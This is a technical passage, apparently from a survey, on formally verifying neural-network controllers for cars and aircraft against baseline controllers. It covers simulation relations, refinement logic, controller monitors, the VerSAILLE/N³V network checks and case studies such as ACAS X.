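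The printed goal reverses the inequality, making the simplified car the slower one. The printed program also tests that car 1 has reached v_cut, so the theorem as written doesn't cover a car that hits the wall before changing mode. This gap is harmless because the two cars are still identical at that point, but a complete theorem would add the case as an alternative.

Two pieces are easy to manage, but the number of cases grows quickly. In 2019, Kolčák and colleagues tried a harder version in which each car's acceleration falls in proportion to 1/v above a speed V. The collision can come before either car passes V, after only one of them has, or after both have in either order. This gives five formulas, two of which are equivalent. The preprint gives a strategy for proving them but not a full formal proof.

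In one of these cases, both cars have just reached V, but the one with the weaker engine has travelled further to get there, so the rule cannot synchronize them by position. Because their speeds are equal, Kolčák and colleagues instead synchronize them by speed and compare their positions. If the weaker car is further along at every given speed, then it is slower at every given position.

### Braking earlier, or later and harder

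The method can prove the motivating claim about earlier emergency braking, although none of the three case studies does so. Let car 1 brake early and car 2 late, both at rate b from the same initial speed. At the position where car 2 starts to brake, it is going at least as fast as car 1 was there. From then on, synchronizing the cars by position gives v₁′ = −b and v₂′ = −b·v₁/v₂, so v₂² − v₁² changes at the rate −2bv₁ + 2bv₁ = 0. The difference was nonnegative when car 2 began to brake, so it stays nonnegative up to the wall. For example, if the cars are travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m from the wall, and b = 6 m/s², braking at once gives a collision at 6.3 m/s and braking half a second later gives one at 12.6 m/s.

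The same calculation works for a controller that brakes later but harder. Car 1, the baseline, brakes at 6 m/s² immediately, and car 2 brakes at 8 m/s² after 0.25 s, both from 20 m/s. Once both are braking, v₂² − v₁² changes at the rate −16v₁ + 12v₁ = −4v₁. Position increases at the rate v₁, so v₂² − v₁² + 4x is constant. At x = 5 m, where car 2 starts to brake, it equals 400 − 340 + 20 = 80. Car 2 is therefore no faster than car 1 exactly when x ≥ 20 m. The invariant thus gives the 20 m boundary of the region where the late-but-harder controller is no worse, without solving either car's equations of motion.

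A braking car eventually stops, which violates the premise that speeds stay positive. Adding v > 0 to the domain of each motion satisfies the premise, since the motion then ends just before the car stops. But it also allows the formula about collision speeds to hold when the learned controller hits a wall that the baseline would have stopped short of. In that case, no pair of runs has both cars at the wall, so the formula is vacuously true.

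One remedy is to prove the comparison at every shared position up to the wall, with x₁ = x₂ as the exit condition. If the baseline stops at some point, its speed tends to zero as it approaches that point. A learned controller that is never faster at the same position must also slow to zero by then, so it cannot drive through. This stronger claim suits a controller that brakes earlier than the baseline. It does not hold for the controller that brakes later but harder, which is faster than the baseline for the first 20 m. The developer of that controller would need a separate proof that it stops whenever the baseline does.

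### Where the method stops

Both synchronizing quantities must strictly increase, which rules out the motivating example because it starts from rest. At that instant v₁ and v₂ are both zero, so the ratio v₁/v₂ is undefined and the premises about forward motion fail. If acceleration is constant, the energy equation handles this case. Synchronizing by speed also works, because the rates of change are then the accelerations, which are positive even at rest. In other cases, someone has to analyze the first moments of motion by hand.

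The exit condition also has to imply that the synchronizing quantities are equal. This is easy with a wall, because both histories end in collisions at the same place. If the obstacle is another moving car, the collisions may happen at different places. One could give each history its own copy of the other car and synchronize by the remaining gap, but this works only if the gap shrinks steadily in both histories, which excludes a car that closes in, falls back and closes in again.

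For certifying a learned controller, the most serious restriction concerns discrete decisions. In the 2019 preprint, Kolčák and colleagues compare continuous motions and leave the comparison of different discrete controls out of scope. The mode-change study does cover a switch, but only one, at a known speed. If two controllers each choose a new command every 0.1 s, one driving at 20 m/s chooses every 2 m and one driving at 10 m/s chooses every metre. When the cars are compared at equal positions, these decisions fall at different points, in an order that depends on the cars' speeds. A journey of unlimited length contains an unlimited number of decisions, so listing every case is impossible. The proof needs an invariant that relates the two control loops, and (Sync) doesn't provide one. This restriction applies to neural controllers because they recompute their command at every step.

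### Testing only the extreme setting

The comparison can be useful even without a proof that the car is safe. Suppose a model M(p) depends on a setting p, such as the acceleration of the engine, and one can prove that a larger p never makes the outcome safer. Kolčák and colleagues point out that this property, called monotonicity, lets testers concentrate on the largest value, p_max. If the collision speed at p_max is acceptable, it is acceptable for every smaller p from the same start. They have in mind product lines, where a manufacturer sells many variants of one design, such as the European market segments A to F. With three settings of ten values each, testers would have to try 1,000 combinations from every starting state, but only one if the outcome is monotone in all three settings.

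They also expect such proofs to be easier than proofs of safety, which must account for every detail of the system. This is plausible because what the two variants share tends to cancel, as the braking rate b did above. But their examples are too small to confirm it for a real car, and the preprint does not work through every case in full for the fading engines, even though each has only two modes.

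The reduction helps only if the extreme setting passes its test. If it fails, the smaller settings may or may not pass, and the tester has to check them. The reduction also depends on choosing the right extreme. In the drag example, a tester who looked only at slow starts and took quadratic drag as the worst case would miss the harder collision that linear drag produces when the starting speed is 2 and the wall is at 0.5.

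The model only has to put the settings in the right order. It doesn't have to predict the collision speed at p_max correctly, because the test there measures that speed on the real car or on a detailed simulator. An error that affects all variants alike, such as a slightly wrong value for road friction, will often leave the order unchanged, but it could easily invalidate a proof that the car stops in time.

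## What does a simulation relation between two systems prove?

Comparing two control loops that decide at different moments requires an invariant over pairs of states, and a simulation relation is such an invariant. It is a formula R about the states of two systems. From any pair of states that satisfies R, every move of the first system must have a matching move of the second that leads to another pair satisfying R. Proving this requires no simulated runs. Engineers also use "simulation" to mean one execution of a computer model, which shows what happens from one start under one set of conditions.

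By induction, every run of the first system then has a matching run in the second, with the two systems' states related by R at every step. If R implies that the first car is no faster than the second, the first car's speed never exceeds the second car's speed at the same step of the matching run.

### The (SIM) rule

Kolčák and colleagues turned this idea into a dL proof rule called (SIM) in their 2019 preprint. It has the same conclusion as (Sync), Γ → [δ₁; δ₂](E → φ). The user supplies R and proves four premises, where Q₁ and Q₂ are the domains of the two motions.

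| Premise | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| R → [δ₁]⟨δ₂⟩R | Simulation | However long car 1 moves, car 2 can move for some time so that R holds again |
| R ∧ E → φ | Support | At the exit, R implies the comparison |
| R → [δ₁; δ₂](E → R) | Essential inclusion | Every exit pair that the cars can reach from a related pair is itself related |
| Γ ∧ Q₁ ∧ Q₂ → R | Initial condition | The cars start in a related pair |

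Take again the two cars that accelerate from rest at 1 and 2 m/s² towards a wall 1 m away. Kolčák and colleagues build R from the solutions, so that it contains exactly the pairs of states that the cars pass through at equal positions. It can be written without square roots:

x₁ = x₂ ∧ v₁ ≥ 0 ∧ v₂ ≥ 0 ∧ v₁² = 2x₁ ∧ v₂² = 2v₁²

The premises then hold for the following reasons:

- **Initial condition.** All four variables are zero, which satisfies R.
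- **Support.** R gives v₂ = √2·v₁, so v₁ ≤ v₂ at the wall.
- **Simulation.** Let car 1 have speed t and move for s more seconds. It reaches speed t + s and position (t + s)²/2. If car 2 moves for s/√2 seconds, its speed rises from √2·t to √2·(t + s), and its position becomes t²/2 + ts + s²/2, which is also (t + s)²/2.
- **Essential inclusion.** From any related pair, car 1 can only reach the wall at speed √2 and car 2 at speed 2. These two states satisfy R.

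Unlike (Sync), this proof has no difficulty with cars that start from rest.

The soundness proof never uses the simulation premise. The initial condition gives R at the start, essential inclusion gives R at the exit, and support then gives φ. But essential inclusion is itself a claim about two runs, with the same form as the conclusion except that R replaces φ. The simulation premise makes essential inclusion easier to prove. In the example, the premise guarantees that car 2 has a related state at the wall. Car 2 is at the wall only once, so its state there must be the related one.

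The simulation premise also rules out empty comparisons. Suppose car 1 uses the learned controller, car 2 uses the baseline, and R requires equal positions (x₁ = x₂). The premise then guarantees that car 2 reaches every position car 1 reaches, so the learned controller cannot hit a wall that the baseline would have stopped short of.

The order of the two systems matters. In the drag example, object 1 has quadratic drag, object 2 has linear drag, and R is x₁ = x₂ ∧ 0 < v₂ ≤ v₁ ≤ 1. Object 1 can match every position that object 2 reaches, but object 2 cannot match every position that object 1 reaches, because object 2 never travels further than a distance of 1 when it starts at speed 1.

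A relation is sometimes easy to guess. For the two accelerating cars, "equal positions and 0 ≤ v₁ ≤ v₂" works as well as the exact R. It is harder to prove the simulation premise, which requires showing that a suitable duration exists for car 2. The direct way is to name the duration, as with s/√2 above, but that usually requires solving the equations of motion explicitly. Kolčák and colleagues therefore considered (SIM) impractical for many properties and turned to time stretching, which needs only the two rates of change. The version they published in 2020 lists time stretching and the synchronization rule among its contributions, but not (SIM).

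### Which runs belong together?

Each car in these examples has only one possible run from a given start. On a real road, other people's choices make many runs possible from the same start, so the meaning of a comparison depends on which runs it pairs.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s when another driver pulls out and stops across the lane, either 30 m or 20 m ahead. The baseline brakes at 6 m/s² immediately. Controller A brakes at 6.5 m/s². Controller B brakes at 8 m/s² if the gap is under 25 m and at only 5 m/s² otherwise. The collision speeds in m/s are:

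| Other driver stops | Baseline | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m ahead | 6.3 | 3.2 | 10.0 |
| 20 m ahead | 12.6 | 11.8 | 8.9 |

If the formula gives each history its own copy of the other driver, it compares all pairs of runs. Controller A then fails, because its 11.8 m/s with the driver at 20 m is worse than the baseline's 6.3 m/s with the driver at 30 m. This comparison is far too strong, since even the baseline fails it against itself, with 12.6 m/s in one run and 6.3 m/s in another.

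A more useful claim fixes the other driver's behaviour and then compares the controllers. In dL, a single variable w can hold the distance at which the driver stops:

Γ → [w := ∗; δ₁; δ₂](x₁ = x₂ = w → v₁ ≤ v₂)

Both motions use the same w, and neither changes it. With the learned controller as car 1, controller A passes and controller B fails because of the crash at 30 m.

A weaker claim requires only that for every run of the learned controller, some run of the baseline is at least as bad. Controller B satisfies this claim because the baseline's collision speed of 12.6 m/s exceeds both of Controller B's. When the baseline has a worst run, the claim is the same as the state-by-state reading with J(s) as the worst possible outcome from s. That reading lets a controller make one driver's mistake more dangerous if it makes a worse mistake less dangerous. Counting the environment's behaviour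 as part of the starting state can exclude such trades.

Definitions of simulation in control theory differ on how closely the two systems' inputs must match. *Dynamic Quantization based Symbolic Abstractions for Nonlinear Control Systems* (2020) requires both systems to receive the same input at every step. *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Interconnected Systems* (2022) limits how far the two inputs may differ with a parameter μ, where μ = 0 forces them to be equal and μ = ∞ allows any choice. Alternating simulation, as Hashimoto, Saoud and colleagues (2020) define it, also separates the controller's choices from the plant's responses. This is useful for designing a controller on a simplified model and then transferring it to the real system, but when both controllers are finished, only the environment's behavior can still vary.

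Comparing two cars at equal positions can conflict with giving them the same environment if that environment changes over time. A patch of ice lies at the same place in both histories, so the synchronized equations can treat friction as a function of position. Another driver who brakes after 3 seconds does so at the same time in both histories, but the two cars reach the same position at different times. The synchronized equations then have to include both cars' clocks and the other driver's state at each of the two times.

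Other drivers also react to the car, so "the same behaviour" could mean the same actions or the same rule for reacting. Suppose the baseline leaves a 40 m gap and another driver cuts into it. The learned controller leaves only 20 m, a gap the driver would not have entered. If the comparison fixes the driver's actions, the driver cuts in anyway and the learned controller looks worse than it is. Fixing the rule is more realistic, but the class of rules needs limits. It could otherwise include a driver who behaves normally until the car departs from what the baseline would have done, then brakes as hard as possible in front of it. Almost no learned controller could pass a comparison that included this driver. A developer making a claim about reacting drivers therefore has to say which drivers it covers, for example by bounding their reaction times and the gaps they accept.

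The weaker claim, which compares worst outcomes, avoids this difficulty. If the controller is deterministic, any rule a driver uses to react to it produces some sequence of actions, and a driver who followed that sequence without reacting would cause the same run. The worst outcome over all rules therefore equals the worst outcome over all sequences, as long as the model permits the same actions in both cases.

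### Worse by at most a known amount

A learned controller rarely matches a baseline exactly. In *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, Girard and Pappas (2007) relaxed simulation to approximate simulation, which lets observed quantities, such as speed or position, differ between related states by at most a fixed amount η. Each move of the first system still needs a matching move of the second. Every run of the first system then has a corresponding run of the second that stays within η of it at every step.

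If a simulation relation bounds the distance between the two systems, the baseline's safety margin carries over to the learned controller, reduced by that bound. For example, if the baseline's car never comes closer than 2 m to an obstacle, and the learned controller's car is always within 0.5 m of the baseline's car, the learned controller's car never comes closer than 1.5 m to an obstacle.

How large η has to be depends on whether the system corrects its errors. Suppose the baseline steers the car towards a target speed v∗ with acceleration λ(v∗ − v), and the learned controller's acceleration differs from this formula by some d(t) of at most Δ in size. Let e be the learned controller's speed minus the baseline's. Subtracting the two equations gives

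e′ = −λe + d(t), with |d(t)| ≤ Δ.

The target speed has cancelled out, because both histories share it. It may even change during the trip. Multiplying by the exponential of λt and integrating gives

|e(t)| ≤ |e(0)|·e^(−λt) + (Δ/λ)(1 − e^(−λt)),

where the e with an exponent is the usual constant 2.718…. If the speeds start equal, they never differ by more than Δ/λ. For Δ = 0.2 m/s² and λ = 0.5 per second, the bound is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 m/s, however long the trip. The relation |e| ≤ 0.4 is an approximate simulation relation for speed with η = 0.4. If the two target speeds could differ by up to μ, the bound would grow to Δ/λ + μ, so a difference of 1 m/s in the targets would raise it to 1.4 m/s.

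The position error has no such limit. Under the formula, the cars can drift 3.2 m apart in the first 10 seconds, and the distance can keep growing at almost 0.4 m/s. Bounding the position error requires a controller that also corrects position, for example by keeping a set gap to the car ahead.

In emergency braking, even the speed error isn't corrected. The deceleration doesn't depend on speed, so λ is zero and the error can grow at rate Δ throughout the braking. If the baseline brakes at 6 m/s² and the learned controller at 5.8 m/s², both from 20 m/s with a wall 34 m away, the baseline stops after 33.3 m, but the learned controller hits the wall at √(400 − 11.6·34) = √5.6 = 2.4 m/s. Before the impact, their speeds at equal times never differ by more than 0.61 m/s. A small η at equal times therefore doesn't guarantee a small difference in collision speed, especially where the baseline only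 just stops. *Towards composition of conformant systems* (2015) adds a tolerance for differences in timing, which helps when two runs pass through similar states at slightly different times.

Control loops also switch between modes, such as cruising and braking. *Approximate Simulation Relations for Hybrid Systems* (Girard, Julius and Pappas, 2007) extends the method to such systems. It uses a simulation function, which is at least as large as the difference between the two systems' observations and which the second system can always keep from rising. In the speed example, the larger of |e| and Δ/λ has both properties. Each mode has its own error bound, and whenever the first system can switch, the second must be able to switch too. A switch may increase the error, so if the system can return to earlier modes, finite bounds may not exist. Girard and colleagues also assume that both systems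 have the same modes and the same possible switches. If the baseline has a few fixed modes, a neural network that replaces it may not meet this assumption.

Proving that a controller is worse than the baseline by at most η does not prove that it is no worse. The allowances also add up if a developer compares each update only with the previous one. At 0.4 m/s per update, ten updates can make the controller worse by 4 m/s. Comparing every version with the original baseline avoids this.

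### Letting a computer search for the relation

Finding R by hand takes insight, but for some systems a computer can search for it. A barrier certificate is a function B of the system's state that is at most zero on the starting states, positive on the bad states, and never rises from one step to the next. A system with such a function can never get from a starting state to a bad one. *Verification of Hyperproperties for Uncertain Dynamical Systems via Barrier Certificates* (Anand, Murali and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to pairs of runs. Its B is a function of two states, and the formula B ≤ 0 serves as R. The paper compares two runs of one system, but the three conditions don't require both runs to come from the same system, so one could come from the learned controller's closed loop and the other from the baseline's.

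The third condition also determines how the runs are paired. If B must not rise for any combination of inputs, the certificate covers all pairs of runs. Anand and colleagues also treat the weaker claim as a game in which, at each step, an opponent picks the first run's input and the prover responds by picking the second's. A shared environment is simpler than either case because both runs receive the same input.

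To find B, they consider only polynomials of a chosen degree and systems whose equations are polynomial. A sum of squares can never be negative, so they replace each condition with a requirement that some polynomial be a sum of squares. Standard optimization software can then search for coefficients that meet these requirements. In one of their two case studies, a heating controller had to keep a room between 20 and 25 °C from any starting temperature within 0.5 °C of 21 °C, and the search took about 19 seconds.

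The other case study, which took about 35 seconds, concerns a car whose starting position is secret. An observer can measure the car's speed to within 0.15 units, so every run that starts in the secret zone needs a partner run that starts elsewhere and has nearly the same speed throughout. The software found a certificate and a formula for the second car's acceleration. But at speeds of 0.6 and 0.5, the printed formula requires an acceleration of at least 0.06, and the model allows only 0.04. A simpler solution that stays within the limit is to start the second car at the same speed as the first and have it copy the first car's acceleration, which is the shared-environment pairing again.

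A failed search proves nothing, as Anand et al. and the survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) both point out. For example, the bound of 0.4 m/s derived above is true, but no polynomial B that meets the three conditions can prove it. While the baseline holds its target speed, the disturbance d can move e from any value strictly between −0.4 and 0.4 to any other and back. Because B can never rise, it must be constant on that range. A polynomial that is constant on a range is constant everywhere, so B cannot be positive for larger errors.

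A slightly weaker third condition solves the problem. Instead of B′ ≤ 0, require B′ ≤ −λB, which lets B rise while it is negative but still prevents it from becoming positive. Take B = e² − 0.16. Its derivative is at most 0.4|e| − e², and

0.4|e| − e² + 0.5(e² − 0.16) = −0.5(|e| − 0.4)² ≤ 0,

so the weaker condition holds and proves the bound.

Certificates for random disturbances are more recent. Cui, Zhao and colleagues use them in *Certificates Synthesis for A Class of Observational Properties in Stochastic Systems* (2026) to bound the probability that a run has the required relation to the system's other runs over a fixed number of steps. Like Anand and colleagues, they match the runs step by step at equal times. To compare collision speeds this way, one would first have to rewrite both closed loops so that each step covers a fixed distance instead of a fixed time.

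## When does a learned controller inherit the baseline's safety proof?

To inherit the baseline's safety proof, a learned controller only has to stay within the behaviours the proof covers; its closed loop doesn't have to match the baseline's step by step. If the proof covers only a single fixed rule, the network would have to copy that rule exactly, and training it would achieve nothing. The proof therefore has to cover a control envelope, such as the one for the car and the wall, which always allows braking and allows acceleration when χ holds.

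Prebet and colleagues recommend making envelopes as general as the proof permits. The proof does not cover a network's choices outside the envelope, even when they are safe.

### Refinement as a formula

Differential refinement logic (dRL) extends dL with formulas of the form α ≤ β, pronounced "α refines β". The formula is true in a state if β can reach every state that α can reach from there. Safety passes from β to α by the axiom

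α ≤ β → ([β]φ → [α]φ).

Every state that α can reach, β can reach too, so if φ holds in every state β can reach, it holds in every state α can reach.

Properties of the form ⟨α⟩φ transfer in the opposite direction, so if α can reach a goal, β can too. A learned controller that refines an envelope may therefore be unable to reach a destination that the envelope permits. In the extreme case, a program with no runs refines every program, so a refinement proof is useful only if the learned controller always produces a command.

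Since α ≤ β is an ordinary formula, it can be true in some states and false in others. For example, a program that does nothing refines x := 1 only where x is already 1. The formula Γ → α ≤ β requires the refinement only where Γ holds. This suits networks, which need to stay within the envelope only in states that can occur.

For closed loops, the claim to prove is (c₁; plant)∗ ≤ (c₂; plant)∗, where c₁ is the learned controller and c₂ the envelope. Prebet and Platzer (2024), in *Uniform Substitution for Differential Refinement Logic*, reduce this to c₁ ≤ c₂, a claim about a single decision. If the two plants differ, the proof must also show that the first plant refines the second after every run of c₁. When the controllers contain no loops or differential equations, an algorithm can decide whether c₁ ≤ c₂. It translates each controller into an arithmetic formula relating old values to new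 ones, then checks whether c₁'s formula implies c₂'s. For example, a controller refines the wall envelope if it accelerates only when it has 10 m more room than χ requires, because that condition implies χ.

The 2024 paper also made dRL usable in practice. The original proof rules were templates, each standing for infinitely many instances, with side conditions that a program would have to check correctly. Nobody had implemented them. Prebet and Platzer replaced the templates with a finite list of concrete formulas and a single substitution rule, which rejects any substitution that would make a formula unsound. Adding the new axioms to KeYmaera X's core took four hours and about 300 lines of code.

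The new version of the logic is also stricter about motion. Motions that follow x′ = 1 and x′ = 2 pass through the same positions, and the original logic treated them as equivalent. In the new version, neither refines the other because their rates of change differ. Time stretching relies on ignoring that difference, so a stretched motion no longer refines the unstretched one.

### Adapting a proof when the design changes

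*Refactoring-as-Propositions* uses refinement to carry a proof through a series of design changes. Some changes are refinements in every state, so the prover can apply them anywhere in a program. Others are refinements only under conditions that hold at a particular place in the program, and the prover determines what the user must prove there. The hardest changes introduce new variables. Suppose an engineer adds the steps ?x = 0; x := 1 to a control loop that never uses x. The first pass succeeds but sets x to 1, so the second fails the test. This eliminates every longer run, and a safety theorem can become true only because the unsafe runs are gone. Neural networks also introduce new variables, such as the scores they use to pick an action, so a refinement proof must ignore those variables without eliminating runs.

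The paper applies local refinement to ACAS X, the aircraft collision-avoidance system. An earlier verification had described the region where an advisory is safe in two ways, one easy to reason about and one fast enough to compute on board. The two descriptions agree only under certain assumptions, and transferring the safety proof from one to the other took over 200 proof commands, compared with 16 using local refinement. Another application starts from a car whose controller regains control at the exact moment the car reaches the last safe position. This car is easy to verify but impossible to build, and four refactorings turn its proof into one for a controller that runs at timed intervals. The resulting condition for acceleration is the χ of the wall example.

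These techniques cannot directly justify a change that adds behaviour to a safe system. For example, a network that brakes at 8 m/s² adds behaviour if the envelope allows only braking at exactly 6 m/s². Braking harder in front of a wall is harmless, but someone must first prove that a wider envelope is safe. The wider envelope replaces the command a := −b with a choice of any a ≤ −b that the brakes can deliver. The invariant was p ≥ 0 with p = 2b(m − x) − v². The Lie derivative of p is now −2v(a + b), which is never negative when a ≤ −b, so the invariant still holds and the wider envelope is safe.

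### From an envelope to a condition on commands

Mitsch notes in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that writing out a trained network's many parameters in a hybrid-system model usually makes a proof for unlimited time infeasible. It is more practical to turn the envelope into an arithmetic condition on the network's inputs and outputs. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) showed how to derive such a condition automatically, with a proof that it is correct.

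Let x stand for the variables' values before the controller runs and x⁺ for their values afterwards. The formula ⟨ctrl⟩(x = x⁺) is true exactly when the envelope ctrl can change the old values into the new ones. ModelPlex applies the axioms of dL to this formula until no program constructs remain. The result is a controller monitor, an arithmetic formula that checks whether the proof covers a given command. The monitor is at least as strict as the original formula.

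Prebet and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately simple car at position p on a line. The controller sets the velocity v directly, runs at least once every T seconds, and must keep p > 0. The envelope is v := ∗; ?(p + Tv > 0), which allows any velocity that keeps the car at a positive position until the next decision. The derivation takes three lines:

- ⟨v := ∗; ?(p + Tv > 0)⟩(v = v⁺)
- there is a v such that p + Tv > 0 and v = v⁺
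- p + Tv⁺ > 0

The full monitor also requires the controller to leave p unchanged and reset its clock. For the car and the wall, the same procedure gives a⁺ = −b ∨ (a⁺ = A ∧ χ).

Mitsch and Platzer explain why checking the safety condition or the invariant directly does not work. By the time the safety condition is false, the crash has happened, and once the invariant is false, the proof no longer guarantees that any available action will prevent a crash. The controller monitor instead checks a command before the plant has responded to it. They designed monitors to run alongside a controller, but the monitor's formula can also serve as a specification that a network must meet before deployment.

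### Mirroring the network

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses the monitor in this way. Its method, VerSAILLE, derives a condition on the network alone from a dL proof for an envelope. Any network that meets the condition can replace the envelope without losing the safety guarantee.

A very small network is enough to show the steps. Let the car on the line use T = 0.5 s, and let the network have one input p, two hidden neurons and one output:

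h₁ = max(0, p), h₂ = max(0, p − 5), v⁺ = h₂ − h₁.

The function max(0, z), called a ReLU, is the most common building block in networks of this kind. This network drives the car towards zero at 5 m/s and slows it down over the last 5 m.

The dL proof is about programs, so the network needs a counterpart in dL. Teuber and colleagues call it a nondeterministic mirror:

v⁺ := ∗; ?κ(p, v⁺); v := v⁺

The formula κ is true exactly when v⁺ is the network's output for the input p. The mirror assigns v⁺ an arbitrary value and discards the run unless κ is true. In κ, each ReLU becomes a case distinction, and the hidden values h₁ and h₂ are existentially quantified. The network has an output for every input, so some run always survives this check, and the mirror cannot satisfy a safety theorem by having no runs.

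The condition on the network is that the invariant implies the monitor. For the car on the line, this is

p > 0 → p + Tv⁺ > 0.

A network verifier searches for a counterexample, an input with p > 0 for which the output gives p + 0.5v⁺ ≤ 0. The two ReLUs divide the positive inputs into two cases:

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | v⁺ | p + 0.5v⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 < p ≤ 5 | p | 0 | −p | 0.5p |
| p > 5 | p | p − 5 | −5 | p − 2.5 |

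The last column is positive in both rows, so there is no counterexample and the network passes. For p ≤ 0, both neurons output zero, v⁺ is zero and the monitor is false, but the invariant excludes those positions. Without the invariant, the verifier would reject the network because of states the car never enters.

Small changes can reverse the result. If the controller runs only once a second, p + Tv⁺ is exactly zero for every p up to 5, and the network fails. If training had left an error of −0.1 in the output, the network would fail for 0 < p ≤ 0.1, where it would drive into the forbidden region at low speed.

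### Why one decision is enough

The verifier looked at a single decision and knew nothing about motion. The conclusion nevertheless holds for unlimited time, by induction over the decisions:

1. The car starts in a state that satisfies the invariant.
2. In any such state, the network's command satisfies the monitor, so it is a command the envelope could have given.
3. The dL proof shows that after any command from the envelope, the plant keeps the system safe and the invariant still holds at the next decision.
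4. Step 2 therefore applies again.

In the example, a car that starts at 8 m and decides every half second moves to 5.5 m, 3 m, 1.5 m and 0.75 m, and then keeps halving its distance. Following this motion for a fixed number of steps would not show that later steps are safe. The induction covers every step, because the dL proof already covers the physics. After retraining the network, the engineer only has to repeat the network check.

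Teuber and colleagues prove the general theorem for networks with most common activation functions, including the smooth sigmoid and tanh. The theorem assumes exact real arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds its results. The theorem also relies on the verifier, a separate program outside KeYmaera X's small core.

Many networks behave sensibly only within the range of inputs covered in training. VerSAILLE can restrict the check to such a range R by adding the test ?R after each step of the plant. A failed test discards the run, so the resulting theorem covers only runs that stay within R, and someone has to show separately that the car cannot leave R.

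A network that fails the check may still avoid a crash. The late-but-harder controller coasts for 0.25 s and then brakes at 8 m/s², so it needs 30 m to stop from 20 m/s and stops safely if the wall is 34 m away. An envelope based on braking at 6 m/s² forbids the coasting, because it leaves the car 29 m from the wall, too close to stop at that rate. An envelope based on 8 m/s² would allow it. Rejection may therefore mean that the network is dangerous or that the envelope is too conservative.

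### Polynomial conditions and linear verifiers

Standard network verifiers could handle the example because its condition contains no products of variables. They check whether a network can map any input in a flat-sided region to an output in one of several unsafe regions, which must also have flat sides. But stopping distances depend on v², and realistic monitors combine many conditions with "and" and "or". Teuber and colleagues' Mosaic algorithm breaks such a condition into pieces that these verifiers can handle.

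Mosaic first adds linear approximations. For example, the invariant for the wall with b = 6 is v² ≤ 12D for a distance D. Because (v − 10)² cannot be negative, v² is at least 20v − 100, so every state in the invariant also satisfies the linear condition 20v − 100 ≤ 12D. Adding this implication doesn't change the query's meaning. In practice the algorithm uses several line segments for each curve to keep the approximation close.

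Mosaic then divides the inputs into non-overlapping regions and gathers all the unsafe outputs for each region into one linear query. For one of the aircraft networks, it needed about 19,000 queries, whereas rewriting the formula case by case could produce up to 39 trillion combinations, because the same inputs recur with different output conditions.

The linear verifier may report false alarms. A car at 15 m/s, 17 m from the wall, satisfies the linear condition (200 ≤ 204) but not the true invariant (225 > 204). If the network accelerates there, the verifier reports a counterexample from a state the proof doesn't cover. Mosaic removes such cases by dividing the check into regions where each ReLU neuron stays either on or off, so the network reduces to a linear formula. An exact solver can then check the original polynomial condition on each region. The solver only has to handle the network's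 inputs, of which a controller may have two or three, instead of hundreds of neurons.

This last step makes the method complete as well as sound. It reports a network as unsafe only if a real counterexample exists, and it can list every region that contains one. The run time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The theory covers any network made of linear pieces, while the published tool, N³V, handles ReLU networks.

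### Cruise control

Teuber and colleagues' first case study is adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another driving at constant speed. The envelope allows full braking at any time, and other accelerations when the car can still stop closing the gap afterwards. The controller decides at least once every 0.1 s. They trained two networks, one with two layers of 64 ReLUs and one with four, and each analysis took 47 to 300 seconds.

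The larger network failed because about 3% of its inputs led to unsafe commands, and runs that started from the regions N³V had found ended in crashes. Teuber and colleagues then retrained the network twice, starting about 13% of the training runs in those regions. The retrained network passed except in a small region with distances below 0.08 and relative speeds between −2 and 0.1. They propose using an emergency brake there. The guarantee for unlimited time requires the condition to hold throughout the invariant, so it applies to the network together with that brake.

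This is a benchmark more than a model of a real car. The limits on braking and acceleration are both 100, which no car could achieve if the units are metres and seconds. The printed formulas are also inconsistent about the sign of the relative acceleration, so anyone reusing the envelope should start from the published model files.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

The second case study uses networks that other researchers built for a vertical version of ACAS X. The study considered eight previous advisories, with one network for each. Each network has six layers of 45 ReLUs and chooses among nine advisories, such as "do not climb" or "descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more". The envelope came from the earlier dL verification of ACAS X. An advisory fails if it can lead to a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

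For intruders in level flight, Teuber and colleagues checked heights up to 8,000 feet above or below, vertical speeds up to 100 feet per second, and times to the encounter between 6 and 40 seconds:

| Previous advisory | Result | Run time | Unsafe regions | First one found after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Proved | 0.35 h | none | – |
| Do not descend | Proved | 0.28 h | none | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | Refuted | 5.45 h | 49,428 | 0.04 h |
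| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | Refuted | 5.18 h | 34,658 | 0.08 h |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Refuted | 4.05 h | 5,360 | 0.97 h |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Refuted | 4.89 h | 11,323 | 0.36 h |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Refuted | 3.66 h | 5,259 | 1.39 h |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Refuted | 4.45 h | 7,846 | 0.53 h |

In one counterexample, the network changes the pilot's advisory from climb to descend. The aircraft nearly collide six seconds later, although a better advisory would have kept them apart.

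The two proofs leave out the advisory "clear of conflict", as the earlier verification did. When Teuber and colleagues let the intruder climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples for these two networks as well. Each advisory also selects the network that runs next, so the system can switch from a proved network to a refuted one. The proof for "do not climb" needed a complete method, because the linear approximation alone produced false alarms that only the exact check could remove.

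### Steering in wind

In the third case study, an airship has to avoid obstacles in a changing wind. Teuber and colleagues adapted an existing proof and trained a network for 1.4 million steps. The network then flew the airship for 30,000 steps without a crash, and they expected it to be safe or nearly safe.

In 4.1 hours, N³V found potentially unsafe commands in large parts of the input space, with concrete counterexamples in 72 regions. Training had drawn the gusts uniformly at random, and the network failed only under particular sequences of gusts that almost never occur by chance. The envelope requires safety for every sequence of gusts the model allows, so the check exposed a weakness that neither training nor the test flight had revealed.

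### Comparison with closed-loop tools

Closed-loop verifiers analyze the network and the plant together to compute which states the system can reach. They need no envelope, but each step adds approximation error, and Mitsch notes that this limits their guarantees to seconds in practice. Recent work is still restricted to finite time. *Closing the Loop* (2026), for example, defines safety over a fixed number of time steps.

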